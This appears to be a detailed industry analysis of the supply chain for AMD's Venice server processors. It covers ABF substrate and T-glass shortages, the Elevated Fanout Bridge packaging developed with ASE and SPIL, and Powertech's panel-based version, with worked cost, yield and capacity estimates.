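Two materials in these boards each come largely from one Japanese company. Ajinomoto, better known for food, makes the insulating film, called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), and the boards are known as ABF substrates. Nittobo makes most of the low-expansion glass cloth, known as T-glass.

t.media puts Nittobo's share of T-glass supply for ABF substrates at roughly 70%, while Kinsus has put Nittobo's share of electronic-grade glass fibre above 90%, according to 聯合新聞網's *景碩2026年台灣六廠擴ABF載板產能 應對AI需求供不應求* (2026). The two figures may describe different markets. Either way, the substrate makers have no quick replacement if Nittobo falls short.

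In November 2025, Taiwanese makers expected T-glass supply to fall 10–20% short of demand in 2026, according to Wang's *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026*. The shortage seems to have eased a little since then. Unimicron told investors that its raw-material shortfall had narrowed from about 15% to under 10% as other suppliers passed their tests and began to deliver. Kinsus expects more relief when Nittobo opens new capacity in 2027. But 聯合新聞網's *ABF 載板長期結構性供不應求 台廠搶先擴日廠 Ibiden 也加碼大擴產* still lists the film, the glass cloth and long waits for equipment as limits on expansion.

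### Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus

AMD did not disclose how much it buys from each of the three substrate makers it named, or which of them makes the substrate for Venice. More is known about the three companies' expansion plans.

Unimicron has the most detailed plan. It expects its ABF capacity to grow by 30–40% in 2027, from new lines at its Guangfu plant and older lines being converted from phone substrates. A plant at Yangmei will follow in 2028. Customers have signed contracts for the next five years of output from both sites and had to pay in advance. The prepayments Unimicron received in 2026 exceed the cost of building the two plants, so its customers bear most of the risk that demand will fall.

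Kinsus is spending most of its 2026 investment budget on ABF lines at its sixth plant in Taiwan. It expects demand to hold up until 2030 and the worldwide shortage to become severe in 2028. Nan Ya PCB expected its capital spending to rebound sharply in 2026, perhaps to a record, according to DIGITIMES's *Nan Ya PCB to ramp up capacity as AI chips drive demand*.

These companies have reason to be careful because they have been through a similar boom. Fortune (2021) reported that Nan Ya PCB planned to raise its ABF capacity 40% above the 2020 level by 2023, and that Unimicron had already promised most of its capacity to customers up to 2025. Demand for computers then fell after the pandemic, and the makers cut back. All three restarted their expansion only in 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play*. The 2021 bookings did not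 prevent the slump, which helps explain why Unimicron now wants cash first.

Forecasts of the shortage mostly agree on its direction. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, expected a gap of 20%, with no output from newly built plants until 2027. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) forecasts a larger shortfall in high-end capacity in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Much of this forecasting comes from the makers and their investors, who benefit when customers believe that supply is tight, but the size of the prepayments suggests that customers do believe it.

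By August, AMD, Nvidia and the large cloud companies had secured ABF supply through 2028 and were pressing makers to plan for 2029 and 2030, Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*. The amounts are not public. Nvidia is paying for part of Unimicron's expansion at Guangfu and was reportedly in talks with Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB, so AMD may end up sharing all three of its named suppliers with its largest rival. The makers want several customers so that no single one can leave them with idle plants. AMD can't easily turn to other suppliers, because testing and approving a new one takes years, according to TVBS News (2026).

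AMD's growth plans are large compared with these expansions. If its need for substrates doubled in 2027, in line with server revenue, while its suppliers' capacity grew by 35%, AMD would need about one and a half times its present share of their output. The need may grow more slowly than revenue, since part of the revenue growth may come from higher prices, but larger boards with more layers would increase it again. AMD would have to win the extra share from other customers who are also paying in advance.

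## The Elevated Fanout Bridge, developed with ASE and SPIL

From the 2019 EPYC generation, code-named Rome, until Venice, AMD connected the chiplets in its server processors with wires in the substrate, according to Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026). Substrate wiring is cheap, and it was good enough because server processors moved fairly little data between chiplets. Venice moves much more. It can read 1.6 terabytes per second from main memory, up from 0.61 for Turin, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026), and this data has to cross from the input-output chiplets to the compute chiplets. AMD has therefore moved these links onto the silicon bridges of the EFB.

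### Why substrate wiring is slow and wastes power

A chiplet sends and receives signals through metal contacts on its underside. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging chiplets, gives a spacing of 150–200 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) for contacts on a substrate and 30–60 microns for those on silicon. A square millimetre has room for about 44 contacts at a spacing of 150 microns, but about 490 at 45 microns.

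Substrate wires are also wide. If we assume that each wire and each gap is 10 microns across, one layer carries 50 wires per millimetre of chip edge. Wires and gaps of 2 microns would allow 250, and 1 micron would allow 500. In *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures*, AMD packaging architect Dhavaleswarapu (2024) lists similar numbers for the finer methods, with 220–250 wires per millimetre in each layer of fan-out wiring, which packagers build on moulded resin, and 500–1,000 in silicon.

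A designer can make up for few wires by sending bits faster through each one. But fast signals fade and interfere with signals on neighbouring wires, and *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) explains that this interference limits what substrate links can carry. The chiplets then need larger circuits at both ends to recover the signal, and these circuits use more energy per bit.

Two formulas give the size of the effect:

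bandwidth per millimetre of edge = wires per millimetre × data rate per wire

power = bits per second × energy per bit

One terabyte per second is 8 trillion bits per second, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. So a link that uses 2 picojoules per bit needs 16 watts to carry one terabyte per second, and one that uses 0.5 picojoules per bit needs 4 watts.

| | Ordinary substrate | Fan-out wiring | Silicon bridge |
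|---|---|---|---|
| Wires per mm, one layer | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Data rate per wire | 16 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth per mm of edge | 100 GB/s | 250 GB/s | 500 GB/s |
| Energy per bit | 2 pJ | 0.3 pJ | 0.3 pJ |
| Power for 1 TB/s | 16 W | 2.4 W | 2.4 W |

The wire counts for fan-out wiring and silicon fall within AMD's ranges, as does the 0.3 picojoules (AMD gives 0.2–0.3 for EFB). The data rates and the whole substrate column are illustrative. Real links carry somewhat less, because designers use some of the wiring as shielding. Samsung left three quarters of the layers for signals in one recent interposer design, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026).

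With these inputs, carrying memory data at full speed over a substrate would take about 10 watts in Turin and 26 in Venice. Bridges would reduce the Venice figure to about 4 watts. That saves 22 watts, less than 4% of the 600 watts that the largest Venice can draw. The chiplets also exchange other data, so the total saving would be larger.

AMD more likely made the change to save power and to free substrate layers for Venice's 16 memory channels than because the chiplets lacked room along their edges. An even share of the memory bandwidth is 200 gigabytes per second for each of the eight compute chiplets, which takes only 2 millimetres of edge on the illustrative substrate. Chips and Cheese measured these chiplets at about 165 square millimetres, so they have edge to spare. AMD may also have wanted lower latency. *Heterogenous Integration in High Volume* (Lambert, 2025) gives lower power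 and lower latency as AMD's reasons for using 2.5D packaging in a laptop processor, the Ryzen AI Max.

### How a packager builds it

AMD describes EFB as a "die last" method, meaning that the chiplets go on after the bridges and most of the wiring are in place. ASE and SPIL have each presented such a process. The steps below combine the ASE process in *Warpage Evaluation in Embedded Bridge Package for Advanced Package Solutions* (Wudjud, Lo and colleagues, 2025) with the SPIL process that 3D InCites (2020) described. The process for Venice may differ in detail.

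1. The packager starts with a flat carrier, made of glass in SPIL's process, which supports everything until near the end. It plates tall copper pillars onto the carrier, over a first layer of wiring in SPIL's version. The pillars will later bring power up to the chiplets.
2. A machine places the bridges between the pillars. Each bridge is a thin piece of silicon that contains only wiring.
3. The packager covers pillars and bridges with a moulding compound, a resin that hardens around them, and grinds the surface down until the copper shows.
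4. It builds a layer or more of fan-out wiring on the ground surface and adds tiny solder contacts, called microbumps.
5. It places the chiplets on the microbumps, so that each bridge lies beneath the edges of two neighbours. It melts the solder, fills the narrow gap under the chiplets with liquid resin, and moulds the whole wafer a second time.
6. It removes the carrier, puts larger solder bumps on the underside, and saws the wafer into modules.
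7. It solders each module to a substrate.

A signal between two chiplets goes down into the bridge, across it and back up. Such links can only be about 2–4 millimetres long, according to *PlaceIT* (2025), so the chiplets have to sit almost edge to edge.

"Elevated" refers to the position of the bridge. Intel's older method puts the bridge in a cavity in the substrate. AMD's Swaminathan (2022) explains in *The next frontier* that AMD preferred to raise it above the substrate, among the copper pillars, and to thin it so that it adds almost no height. The packager can then make the whole module as one unit with the precise methods used for chip wiring, without forming microbumps on the much rougher substrate. Swaminathan cites better placement accuracy as one benefit.

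### Alignment, bending and yield

Even so, placing the bridges is difficult. ASE modelled a bridge 12 millimetres long. If a bridge that long turns by a tenth of a degree, its ends move by about 10 microns, nearly a quarter of the distance between contacts spaced 45 microns apart. The packager can't simply shift the wiring above to match, because the same layer also has to meet the pillars and the other bridges.

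SPIL ran into this problem with a more advanced version of its bridge, which has vertical copper connections through the silicon. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power up through the bridge as well as around it. *Fan-Out Embedded Bridge with TSV (FO-EB-T) Package Solution for enhancing HPC application*, by Lin, Ho and Wang, reports that some bridges shifted when SPIL's engineers used copper alone to join the underside of the bridge to the contacts below. The contacts still touched but overlapped only partly, which could lead to cracks. Solder was easier to control and survived 3,000 temperature cycles.

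Like a large substrate, the module bends as it cools. SPIL's test modules, which measured about 3,000 square millimetres, bent more when SPIL used a larger processor chip, and more still when it embedded small components to steady the voltage. Those components can cut electrical noise by up to 40%, so leaving them out to reduce bending could increase noise, which matters especially in a processor that draws as much current as Venice.

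ASE found a similar trade-off in computer simulations. The arrangement of embedded parts had little effect on how much its module bent, but the peak stress rose from 21 to 40 megapascals as ASE added more and larger power components beside two bridges.

Bending causes the most trouble when the packager mounts the module on the substrate. In the usual method, the package goes through an oven, where the module can curl while the solder melts. For large modules, SPIL recommends thermal compression bonding, in which a heated tool presses the module down and controls its height above the substrate. Lin and colleagues found this about as fast as the usual method. They also found that modules with real memory stacks and modules with blank silicon in their place bent in opposite directions when hot. Venice has no memory stacks in its package, so results from accelerator tests may not apply to it.

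Each additional part also adds a chance of failure. Suppose a processor has ten bridges and ten chiplets, and the packager places each of them correctly 99.5% of the time. About 5% of modules then fail at the bridges, and about 5% of the rest fail at the chiplets. Bridge failures cost little if the packager can find them by testing and leave those positions empty. Each chiplet failure can waste ten good chiplets, eight of which come from TSMC's 2-nanometre process. This is why packagers attach the chiplets last. Semiconductor Engineering's *Reliability Performance Of S-Connect Module (Bridge Technology) For Heterogeneous Integration Packaging* gives the same reason for a comparable bridge process.

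### EFB compared with CoWoS and EMIB

The main 2.5D methods differ in how much silicon they put under the chiplets. TSMC's CoWoS-S uses a silicon interposer, a single sheet under all the chiplets. The interposer gives fine wiring everywhere, but all power and outside signals have to pass through it, so it needs TSVs. It also has to be made in a chip factory, which makes it much more expensive than organic wiring.

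A bridge puts silicon only where two chiplets meet. The two bridges in ASE's simulation cover 66 square millimetres of an 865-square-millimetre module, so an interposer the size of the module would need about 13 times as much silicon.

TSMC's CoWoS-L also uses bridges and is very similar to EFB. For AMD, the main difference is who makes them. Chip Scale Review (2023) describes both CoWoS-L and SPIL's version with TSVs as silicon bridges in moulding compound with fan-out wiring.

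Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) has the longest production record. Intel's *EMIB* (2025) dates high-volume production to 2017 and describes the assembly as standard except for the manufacture of the substrate. The substrate matters more now than in 2017 because it adds work for substrate makers, who are already short of capacity. EFB uses a fairly ordinary substrate, although it still has to be large.

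| Method | Wiring density | Size | Cost | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFB | 500–1,000 wires per mm per layer in the bridges | SPIL has tested modules of about 3,000 mm² | Below CoWoS-S in theory, if yield is good | ASE, SPIL |
| CoWoS-S | 500–1,000 wires per mm per layer throughout | Interposers up to about 2,700 mm² | High, because of the large silicon sheet | TSMC |
| CoWoS-L | Similar to EFB in the bridges, coarser elsewhere | Larger than CoWoS-S | Less silicon than CoWoS-S, but more parts to place | TSMC |
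| EMIB | Contacts 45 microns apart in current products, or about 490 per mm² | Whole packages of 7,350 mm² on sale | Little silicon, but a more difficult substrate | Intel |

The EMIB figure includes the substrate around the chips, so the sizes are not directly comparable. SPIL's 3,000-square-millimetre module sat in a package of about 5,500 square millimetres. The sizes are also not firm limits. ASE already lists modules of more than 5.5 reticles, or over 4,700 square millimetres, as a requirement for high-end products. A reticle is the largest area that a chip factory can print in one exposure, about 860 square millimetres. Intel has built a test package of 57,600 square millimetres, but Ahmad and colleagues found that it was badly warped.

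Estimates of EFB's cost vary. In May, Lisa Su gave cost as a reason for AMD's interest in alternatives to CoWoS, and Wang reported that EFB costs less and takes up less space than a conventional silicon interposer. *PlaceIT* puts bridges and ordinary interposers in the same middle cost category. SemiAnalysis' *The Future Of Packaging Gets Blurry* describes EFB as cheaper in theory but with a higher risk of losing finished packages.

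*Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) modelled the cost of adding memory stacks to a set of compute chiplets. With an organic interposer, the extra cost was less than half the cost of the compute chiplets, and most of it came from bonding failures rather than materials. A silicon interposer added much more. The model did not include bridges, but its results support both the case for using less silicon and the concern about yield.

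### From the Instinct MI200 to Venice

AMD first used EFB in the Instinct MI200 accelerators, announced in 2021. These had two GPU chips, with 58 billion transistors in total, and up to eight stacks of memory. A substrate could not carry the terabytes per second that the memory had to deliver. AMD had used a full silicon interposer for earlier accelerators.

The bridges in the MI250X, a model in that series, connected each GPU chip to its memory stacks. The packager built a separate module for each GPU and mounted both modules on a large substrate, according to SemiAnalysis. The two GPUs therefore still had to communicate through the substrate, the kind of link AMD has now replaced in Venice.

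AMD did not name the packager at the launch. Dick James, of the analysis firm TechInsights, noted that AMD held a patent on such a structure and inferred that a packaging contractor would make it instead of TSMC. AMD had shipped tens of thousands of the modules for one machine, the Frontier supercomputer, by the time Swaminathan wrote about it in 2022.

AMD didn't use EFB in its next accelerator series. The MI300 of 2023 went back to a full silicon interposer with chips stacked on top, and the MI455X uses CoWoS-L. AMD has not explained the change. EFB didn't necessarily fail, since the MI300 was a far more complicated product. But AMD's experience with EFB in volume comes mainly from one accelerator family several years ago.

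Server processors need EFB in larger volumes. About 30,000 modules would once have been a large share of Frontier, but they would fill only about 200 of AMD's Helion processor racks, which each hold 144 of the largest Venice chips. Venice also has more chiplets to join than the MI200 had GPUs, but it has no memory stacks, which are expensive to lose and sensitive to heat.

AMD is also using EFB for Venice, a much more important product than the MI200. When the MI200 was the only product using EFB, a packaging problem would have hurt a small part of AMD's business, but a problem with Venice's packaging could hold back both server sales and Helios racks.

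### What ASE and SPIL have agreed to do

ASE and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) have both belonged to ASE Technology Holding, the world's largest packaging and testing group, since 2018. They keep separate engineering teams and use different names for similar products. ASE sells FOCoS-Bridge (fan-out chip on substrate with a bridge) as part of the VIPack family of methods, according to 聯合新聞網's *AMD點名台封測廠 扇出型先進封裝搶AI商機*. SPIL calls its version FO-EB (fan-out embedded bridge), or FO-EB-T when the bridge has TSVs. EFB is AMD's own name, and AMD has not said how closely the Venice package follows either company's version.

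In its May release, AMD said it was working with ASE, SPIL and other partners to "develop and qualify" the next generation of wafer-based bridges. Developing a bridge means designing its structure and finding process settings that give a good yield, while qualifying it means building sample packages and putting them through tests agreed in advance. In typical qualification tests, SPIL subjected its FO-EB-T packages to repeated heating and cooling, damp heat, and long storage at high temperature, then checked for cracks and separated layers.

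Neither stage obliges AMD to buy a particular number of packages or ASE to build a production line. The companies may also have signed supply contracts, but the release gives no volumes, prices or dates for this work.

The phrase "next generation" is also odd because Venice had already begun its production ramp when AMD issued the release. Its packager must have been able to make the package by then, at least in modest numbers. The phrase may refer to an improved bridge for later versions of Venice or its successors, or it may just be marketing language for the current one. In the release, ASE described working with AMD to "industrialize EFB", which suggests that the technique worked but that ASE still had to make it routine at high volume. This fits Su's comment the next day that EFB development was at an early stage.

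SPIL is the more established of the two in AMD's own disclosures, since AMD named it as a packaging supplier in its annual report for 2025. Investors quoted by 聯合新聞網 said AMD had long worked with both companies and described SPIL as a close partner of Nvidia in packaging AI chips. AMD may therefore have to compete with Nvidia for SPIL's engineers and floor space, as it does for TSMC's.

### ASE's capacity and spending in 2026

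ASE calls its advanced packaging and testing business LEAP, short for leading-edge advanced packaging. In October 2025, ASE's finance chief forecast that LEAP revenue would rise from $1.6 billion in 2025 to $2.6 billion in 2026, 吳 reported. By late 2026, ASE expected more than $4 billion for the year, Mukherjee reported in *ASX's LEAP Demand Accelerates*.

| | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
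|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP revenue | $1.6bn | Over $4bn | About twice 2026 |
| Full-process packaging, part of LEAP | | $300m | Over $1bn |
| Capital spending, whole group | Over $6bn | $11.5bn | |

The 2025 spending figure is an investor estimate from October 2025. ASE's budget for 2026 is larger than AMD's entire $10 billion plan, which covers several years and many companies. AMD's money may help ASE build particular lines sooner, but ASE would be expanding without it. ASE has 22 building projects under way in Taiwan and expects more than half to begin contributing to revenue by the end of 2027.

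ASE spent $2.1 billion on equipment in the third quarter, including $991 million for packaging and $1,067 million for testing (ASE Technology Holding, 2026). Equipment spending in its packaging and testing business was 2.8 times that of a year earlier. The number of testers rose 25% to 8,831, while the number of wirebonders, which connect chips in older kinds of package, fell slightly. Packaging and testing revenue grew 51% to NT$151.5 billion, or about $4.8 billion. In October, this revenue was 50% higher than a year earlier in dollar terms (ASE Technology Holding, 2026).

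These figures cover all of ASE's customers and many kinds of package. ASE does not report how many bridge packages it can make, so its spending is only a rough guide to EFB capacity.

ASE's revenue from full-process packaging is the most useful figure for judging its experience. In this work, ASE carries out the whole 2.5D sequence itself instead of testing or finishing modules that another company has begun. This revenue is $300 million, less than 8% of LEAP revenue in 2026. ASE has not stated whether it includes EFB in this figure, but the small share shows that the company is still new to handling the whole process at scale.

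Spread evenly over four years, AMD's $10 billion would be $2.5 billion a year, or about eight times ASE's full-process revenue from all customers in 2026. Bridge packaging at ASE therefore can't absorb much of the money soon, even if it grows as fast as ASE expects. Some of the rest could go to substrates, testing, ordinary packaging and Powertech's lines.

ASE is more concerned about expanding production than about demand. Its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said in June that customers had taken up the capacity built over the past few years almost at once (Wang, 2026, *ASE sees AI demand stretching packaging capacity into 2030*). In July, he named buildings, equipment, yield and the speed of the production ramp as the real uncertainties for 2027 (魏, 2026, *〈日月光法說〉今年LEAP營收估逾35億美元 明年再翻倍*). EFB's critics share two of these concerns.

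### Is a source outside TSMC worth the risk?

DIGITIMES (2026) presented AMD's work on EFB as support for an alternative to CoWoS. An alternative is appealing because TSMC's packaging lines are crowded, mainly with orders from Nvidia. With EFB, AMD could use bridges in its server processors without having them compete with its own accelerators for TSMC's packaging capacity. But Venice doesn't free any CoWoS capacity that AMD was already using, because earlier EPYC processors had ordinary packages.

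EFB does not reduce AMD's dependence on TSMC for wafers. Su said in May that CoWoS capacity was not a "big concern" and praised TSMC's progress, so cost and bargaining power may matter to AMD as much as supply.

EFB's cost advantage depends on yield. Suppose that EFB is $60 cheaper per processor than CoWoS-L and that each processor's chiplets cost $1,500. If four more packages in every hundred fail with EFB, AMD loses the whole saving. These figures are invented, but chiplets are usually worth much more than the bridges beneath them. During a shortage, AMD also loses a sale when a package fails. The 256-core Venice has a list price of $14,904, so four failures in a hundred would mean nearly $600 in lost sales per processor started.

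AMD and its packagers have not published EFB's yield. The best public evidence is that Venice went from production ramp to general sale in about six months, which would have been difficult if many of the packages had been failing. That timeline doesn't show that the yield matches TSMC's. StorageReview reported in July that demand for AMD's top server processors exceeded supply, but that shortage involved the older Turin generation, which doesn't use EFB.

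ASE may also keep part of the saving. The gross margin of its packaging and testing business rose from 27.3% to 30.6% in one quarter of 2026, helped by fuller factories and more advanced work. With customers waiting for capacity, ASE has little reason to offer AMD a low price.

Using both ASE and SPIL gives AMD more than one set of engineers and factories, which would help if a line broke down. It offers less protection on price or priority, because the same group owns both. Intel is the other company with long experience of bridges, and Ahmad and colleagues consider the new version of EMIB the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators. But Intel is also AMD's main rival in server processors. Powertech is the only packager AMD named in May that is outside the ASE group. Its panel version of the bridge is due to enter mass production by mid-2027, according to Han (2026), in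 *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp*.

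## The panel-based bridge qualified with Powertech

Powertech (PTI) became known for packaging and testing memory chips for companies such as Micron and Kioxia. Under AMD's plan, it will build the bridge package on a large rectangular panel instead of a round wafer. AMD expects this to improve "overall economics", mainly because many more packages fit on a panel.

Silicon wafers are round because chipmakers slice them from a cylindrical crystal. The carrier under a fan-out package only has to support resin, copper and chips, so it can be any shape. Packagers normally use round carriers because they fit tools designed for 300-millimetre wafers. PTI uses panels instead, giving up that convenience for more room.

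### How many packages fit

wafer area = π × 150² ≈ 70,700 mm²

panel area = 510 × 515 ≈ 262,700 mm²

The panel has 3.7 times the area. TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World's First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026) confirms that PTI uses this size and gets about 45 to 90 packages from each panel, depending on package size.

Area alone understates the gain, because square packages fit badly in a circle. A panel has room for 64 modules that are each 60 millimetres square, in eight rows of eight. A wafer has room for at most 12, in rows of two, four, four and two, because the saw's straight cuts require a regular grid. The panel holds 5.3 times as many, and the gap widens for larger modules. The table also includes the smaller panel that ASE and TSMC have chosen.

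| Module | 300 mm wafer | 310 × 310 mm panel | 510 × 515 mm panel | Large panel compared with wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 mm | 21 | 36 | 100 | 4.8 times |
| 60 × 60 mm | 12 | 25 | 64 | 5.3 times |
| 80 × 80 mm | 6 | 9 | 36 | 6 times |
| 100 × 100 mm | 4 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 times |

These counts leave out the width of the saw cuts and the unusable rim, so the real counts would be a little lower. AMD has not published the size of the Venice module. Its eight compute chiplets cover about 1,320 square millimetres, and with the two input-output chiplets included, the module probably belongs near the top of the table, where panels help least.

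A panel holds five times as many packages as a wafer, but the cost of each package falls by less than a factor of five. Plating, moulding and baking treat the whole panel at once, so their cost per package falls a lot. But machines still have to place the bridges and chiplets individually, and Venice has ten chiplets. The wasted rim of a wafer also contains no chips, so reducing that waste saves only resin, copper and machine time.

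TVBS News reported that PTI's method costs roughly 30% less than a silicon interposer. AMD's wafer-based EFB already avoids that interposer, so the figure doesn't show what AMD gains by moving from wafers to panels.

### Why panels are hard to process

Panels bend more than wafers because the bend grows with the square of the width, as it does in substrates. PTI's panel measures 725 millimetres from corner to corner, 2.4 times the width of a wafer, so its corners would rise nearly six times as far. A bent panel is hard to grip and to keep in focus while a machine prints the wiring.

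Samsung, which already packages phone processors on panels, is moving from 600 × 600 millimetre panels to 415 × 510, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Runs Dual-Track Evaluation on CoPoS Pilot Line* (2026). Observers see this as an attempt to limit warping. By the same rule, the change would reduce the bend by 40% but also shrink the panel's area by 41%. Suppliers are also working on the materials, including insulating layers that harden below 180°C and so leave less stress in the panel as it cools, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026).

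Fine wiring is difficult over such a large area. If a panel ends up 10 parts per million larger than its pattern, the pattern is off by 2.5 microns at the middle of one side, about 255 millimetres from the centre. The finest wires are only about 2 microns wide. The same stretch on a wafer gives an error of 1.5 microns at the edge. Printing machines can correct for an even stretch, but chips also shift individually when the resin hardens around them.

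Plating is uneven for a different reason. The current that deposits the copper enters at the panel's edges and has to cross a very thin layer of metal to reach the middle, so copper tends to grow thicker near the contacts. The effect is stronger on a wider panel, and the current also behaves differently at a rectangular panel's corners. Any unevenness in one layer leaves an uneven surface for the next.

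Wafer tools come in standard sizes, but panel makers have not agreed on a standard panel size. Taiwanese display companies use panels of up to 620 × 750 millimetres for simple chips, while TSMC uses 310 × 310. A toolmaker has fewer customers for each size, which raises prices and slows improvement. TSMC is still comparing two sets of equipment on its pilot line, one mainly from large international suppliers and the other from Taiwanese ones.

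A ruined panel also costs more than a ruined wafer. If the chiplets in one processor cost $1,500, the hypothetical figure used earlier for EFB, a panel of 64 holds $96,000 of chiplets and a wafer of 12 holds $18,000. The average loss per package would be the same if panels and wafers failed equally often. But PTI would get less practice with panels, because 64,000 packages take 1,000 panels, compared with more than 5,300 wafers.

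PTI may also put the chips at risk earlier than ASE and SPIL, which attach them last. In its own process, PiFO (Pillar Integration Fan-Out), PTI attaches the chips after a first layer of wiring, moulds them in resin, then adds a second layer of wiring. PTI calls this order "chip-middle" and compares it to TSMC's CoWoS-L, according to 聯合新聞網's *國際半導體展 聚焦CoPoS和面板級封裝量產進展*. If AMD's panel version uses the same order, a fault in the second layer would waste good chips.

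### What AMD has qualified

AMD said in May that it had qualified "the industry's first 2.5D panel-based EFB interconnect" with Powertech, but it did not publish the tests. For tests like SPIL's, a common industry scheme takes 77 samples from each of three production lots and allows no failures. If all 231 samples pass a test, the company can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such packages would fail it.

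At 64 packages per panel, 231 samples would fill fewer than four panels. Passing qualification shows that a well-made package should last, but not that PTI can make a thousand panels a month with few defects, or at a price AMD would accept.

Later reports also suggest that AMD had qualified the interconnect but not yet a finished product. In June, 吳 reported that PTI expected customers to begin validation in the second half of 2026. On 4 November, 魏 reported that validation of the panel product for AMD was still in progress. These reports are compatible with AMD's May announcement if AMD first tested the bridge in sample packages and then moved on to a real processor. The announcement fits this sequence because it refers only to an interconnect.

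It is unclear which processor PTI will package. In AMD's release, PTI's chairman, D.K. Tsai, said the work supports production of "next-generation processors like 'Venice'", but he did not say that PTI will package Venice itself. The first Venice models went on sale before PTI had a production line ready, so they must use another packaging line. PTI's schedule would suit the versions of Venice due in the second half of 2027, or their successors.

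Press reports don't settle the question either. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, lists server processors among PTI's target products. But it also cites Economic Daily News, which describes the mid-2027 product as AI chips with high-bandwidth memory, and Venice has no such memory in its package.

### PTI's spending, capacity and orders

PTI plans to spend NT$70 billion ($2.2 billion) on panel packaging, about as much as its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was NT$69.8 billion according to 聯合新聞網's *力成營收 寫最強9月*. PTI is restructuring less profitable operations abroad, including conventional packaging plants in China, to free money and engineers for the work.

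Much of this spending was under way before AMD's announcement. PTI opened a trial panel line in 2016 and began building a dedicated plant in 2018. LaPedus reported in *Taiwan's Powertech Expands Panel-Level Packaging Capacity* that PTI agreed in late 2025 to buy a display factory in Hsinchu from AUO for NT$6.9 billion. By February 2026, PTI planned to invest NT$43.3 billion that year, with a focus on panel-level packaging, according to DIGITIMES. AMD has not disclosed whether it is paying for any of this, and its promise of future orders may have mattered more than any money it contributed.

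| Date | Capacity, panels a month | Packages a month at 45–90 per panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 45,000–90,000 |
| Mid-2027 | 2,000 | 90,000–180,000 |
| 2028 | 5,000 | 225,000–450,000 |

The 2027 figure is a forecast by investment analysts, and the other two are PTI's plan. AMD's share of the capacity is not public. If it had half in mid-2027, it could get 45,000 to 90,000 packages a month before yield losses, enough to fill roughly 310 to 620 of its Helion racks at 144 processors per rack.

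Broadcom, which designs AI chips for companies such as Google and Meta, is the other main customer. In late August, Han reported that customers had booked most of the capacity, while TrendForce cited reports that AMD, Broadcom and others had taken all that was available for 2027. Tsai said demand was secure until 2030. None of these accounts specifies whether customers have to pay for capacity they book but don't use.

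PTI is also putting $400 million into a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, where production could begin in 2028. PTI says the venture won't affect other customers and that its own core technology will stay in Taiwan, according to 聯合新聞網's *力成攜博通衝面板級封裝 斥資128億元設星國合資公司*. In late October, Taiwan's government was still reviewing the investment. AMD's packages will come mainly from PTI's plant in Hsinchu.

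Analysts expect panel packaging to bring in about NT$3 billion a month at full capacity in 2028. That is NT$600,000 (roughly $19,000) per panel, or about $300 per package when a panel holds 64. At that rate, PTI would need almost two years of full production for its revenue to match what it spent, and much longer for its profit to do so.

Supply-chain sources put yield at 90% in customers' pilot programmes in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *FOPLP Trial Yields Reportedly Reach 90% at Powertech* (2025). By June 2026, 吳 put it at 95%, and PTI is aiming for 95–98%. These reports don't define a good unit or give package sizes, so the figures may not apply to a full-size processor with bridges.

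Even a 95% yield could be expensive. On a panel of 64 packages, an average of 3.2 would fail. If each already contained $1,500 of chiplets, the loss would be $4,800, a quarter of what PTI earns from the panel, and at a 90% yield it would be half.

PTI's schedule has slipped a little, if at all. Reports in February and May put volume production in the first half of 2027. Since July, PTI has said mid-2027, and analysts quoted by 吳 in October expected AMD's production to begin by June 2027. According to 聯合新聞網's *力成法說會／第4季續樂觀*, PTI said at its investor conference on 27 October that validation was going smoothly and the production plan had not changed.

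### Is it really the first?

AMD's claim to have qualified the first panel-based EFB is probably true but narrow, because EFB is AMD's own name for its bridge. Panel packaging in general is older. Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker, has shipped simpler panel packages since 2025, and Samsung took over a panel-packaging business in 2019.

Tsai expects PTI to be the first company in the world to mass-produce an AI product with fan-out panel packaging, according to DIGITIMES's *力成FOPLP攜超微拚2027年首家量產 偕同博通衝光通訊商機* (2026), but ASE could do so sooner.

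| Company | Panel size | Intended use | Expected volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTI | 510 × 515 mm | AI and server chips, optical parts | Mid-2027 |
| ASE | 310 × 310 mm | AI and other high-performance chips, with or without bridges | End of 2026 to first half of 2027 |
| TSMC | 310 × 310 mm | Large AI chips | 2028–2029, after trial production in 2027 |

Five days after AMD's announcement, ASE (2026) described its own panel line as an industry first because it is automated and uses the 310-millimetre size. ASE expected production to begin in the first half of 2027. TrendForce's *ASE Targets FOPLP Mass Production by End-2026, Launches 15 Expansion Projects* (2026) reports that a month later ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, told shareholders production would begin by the end of 2026. ASE could start before PTI on either date, although it hasn't said whether its first panels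 will contain bridges.

ASE's line is also a possible alternative for AMD, which is already developing the wafer version of EFB with ASE. ASE says it uses the same design rules on panels as on wafers, so moving a package from wafers to panels should not take much redesign. ASE's smaller panel loses some of the capacity gain, holding 25 modules of 60 millimetres instead of the 64 on PTI's, but it should bend only about a third as much.

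TSMC is moving more slowly. In April, TSMC (2026) told analysts that it was building a pilot line for its panel method, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), and expected production "a couple of years later". Shilov (2026) reported that the company doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon, even for the largest processors.

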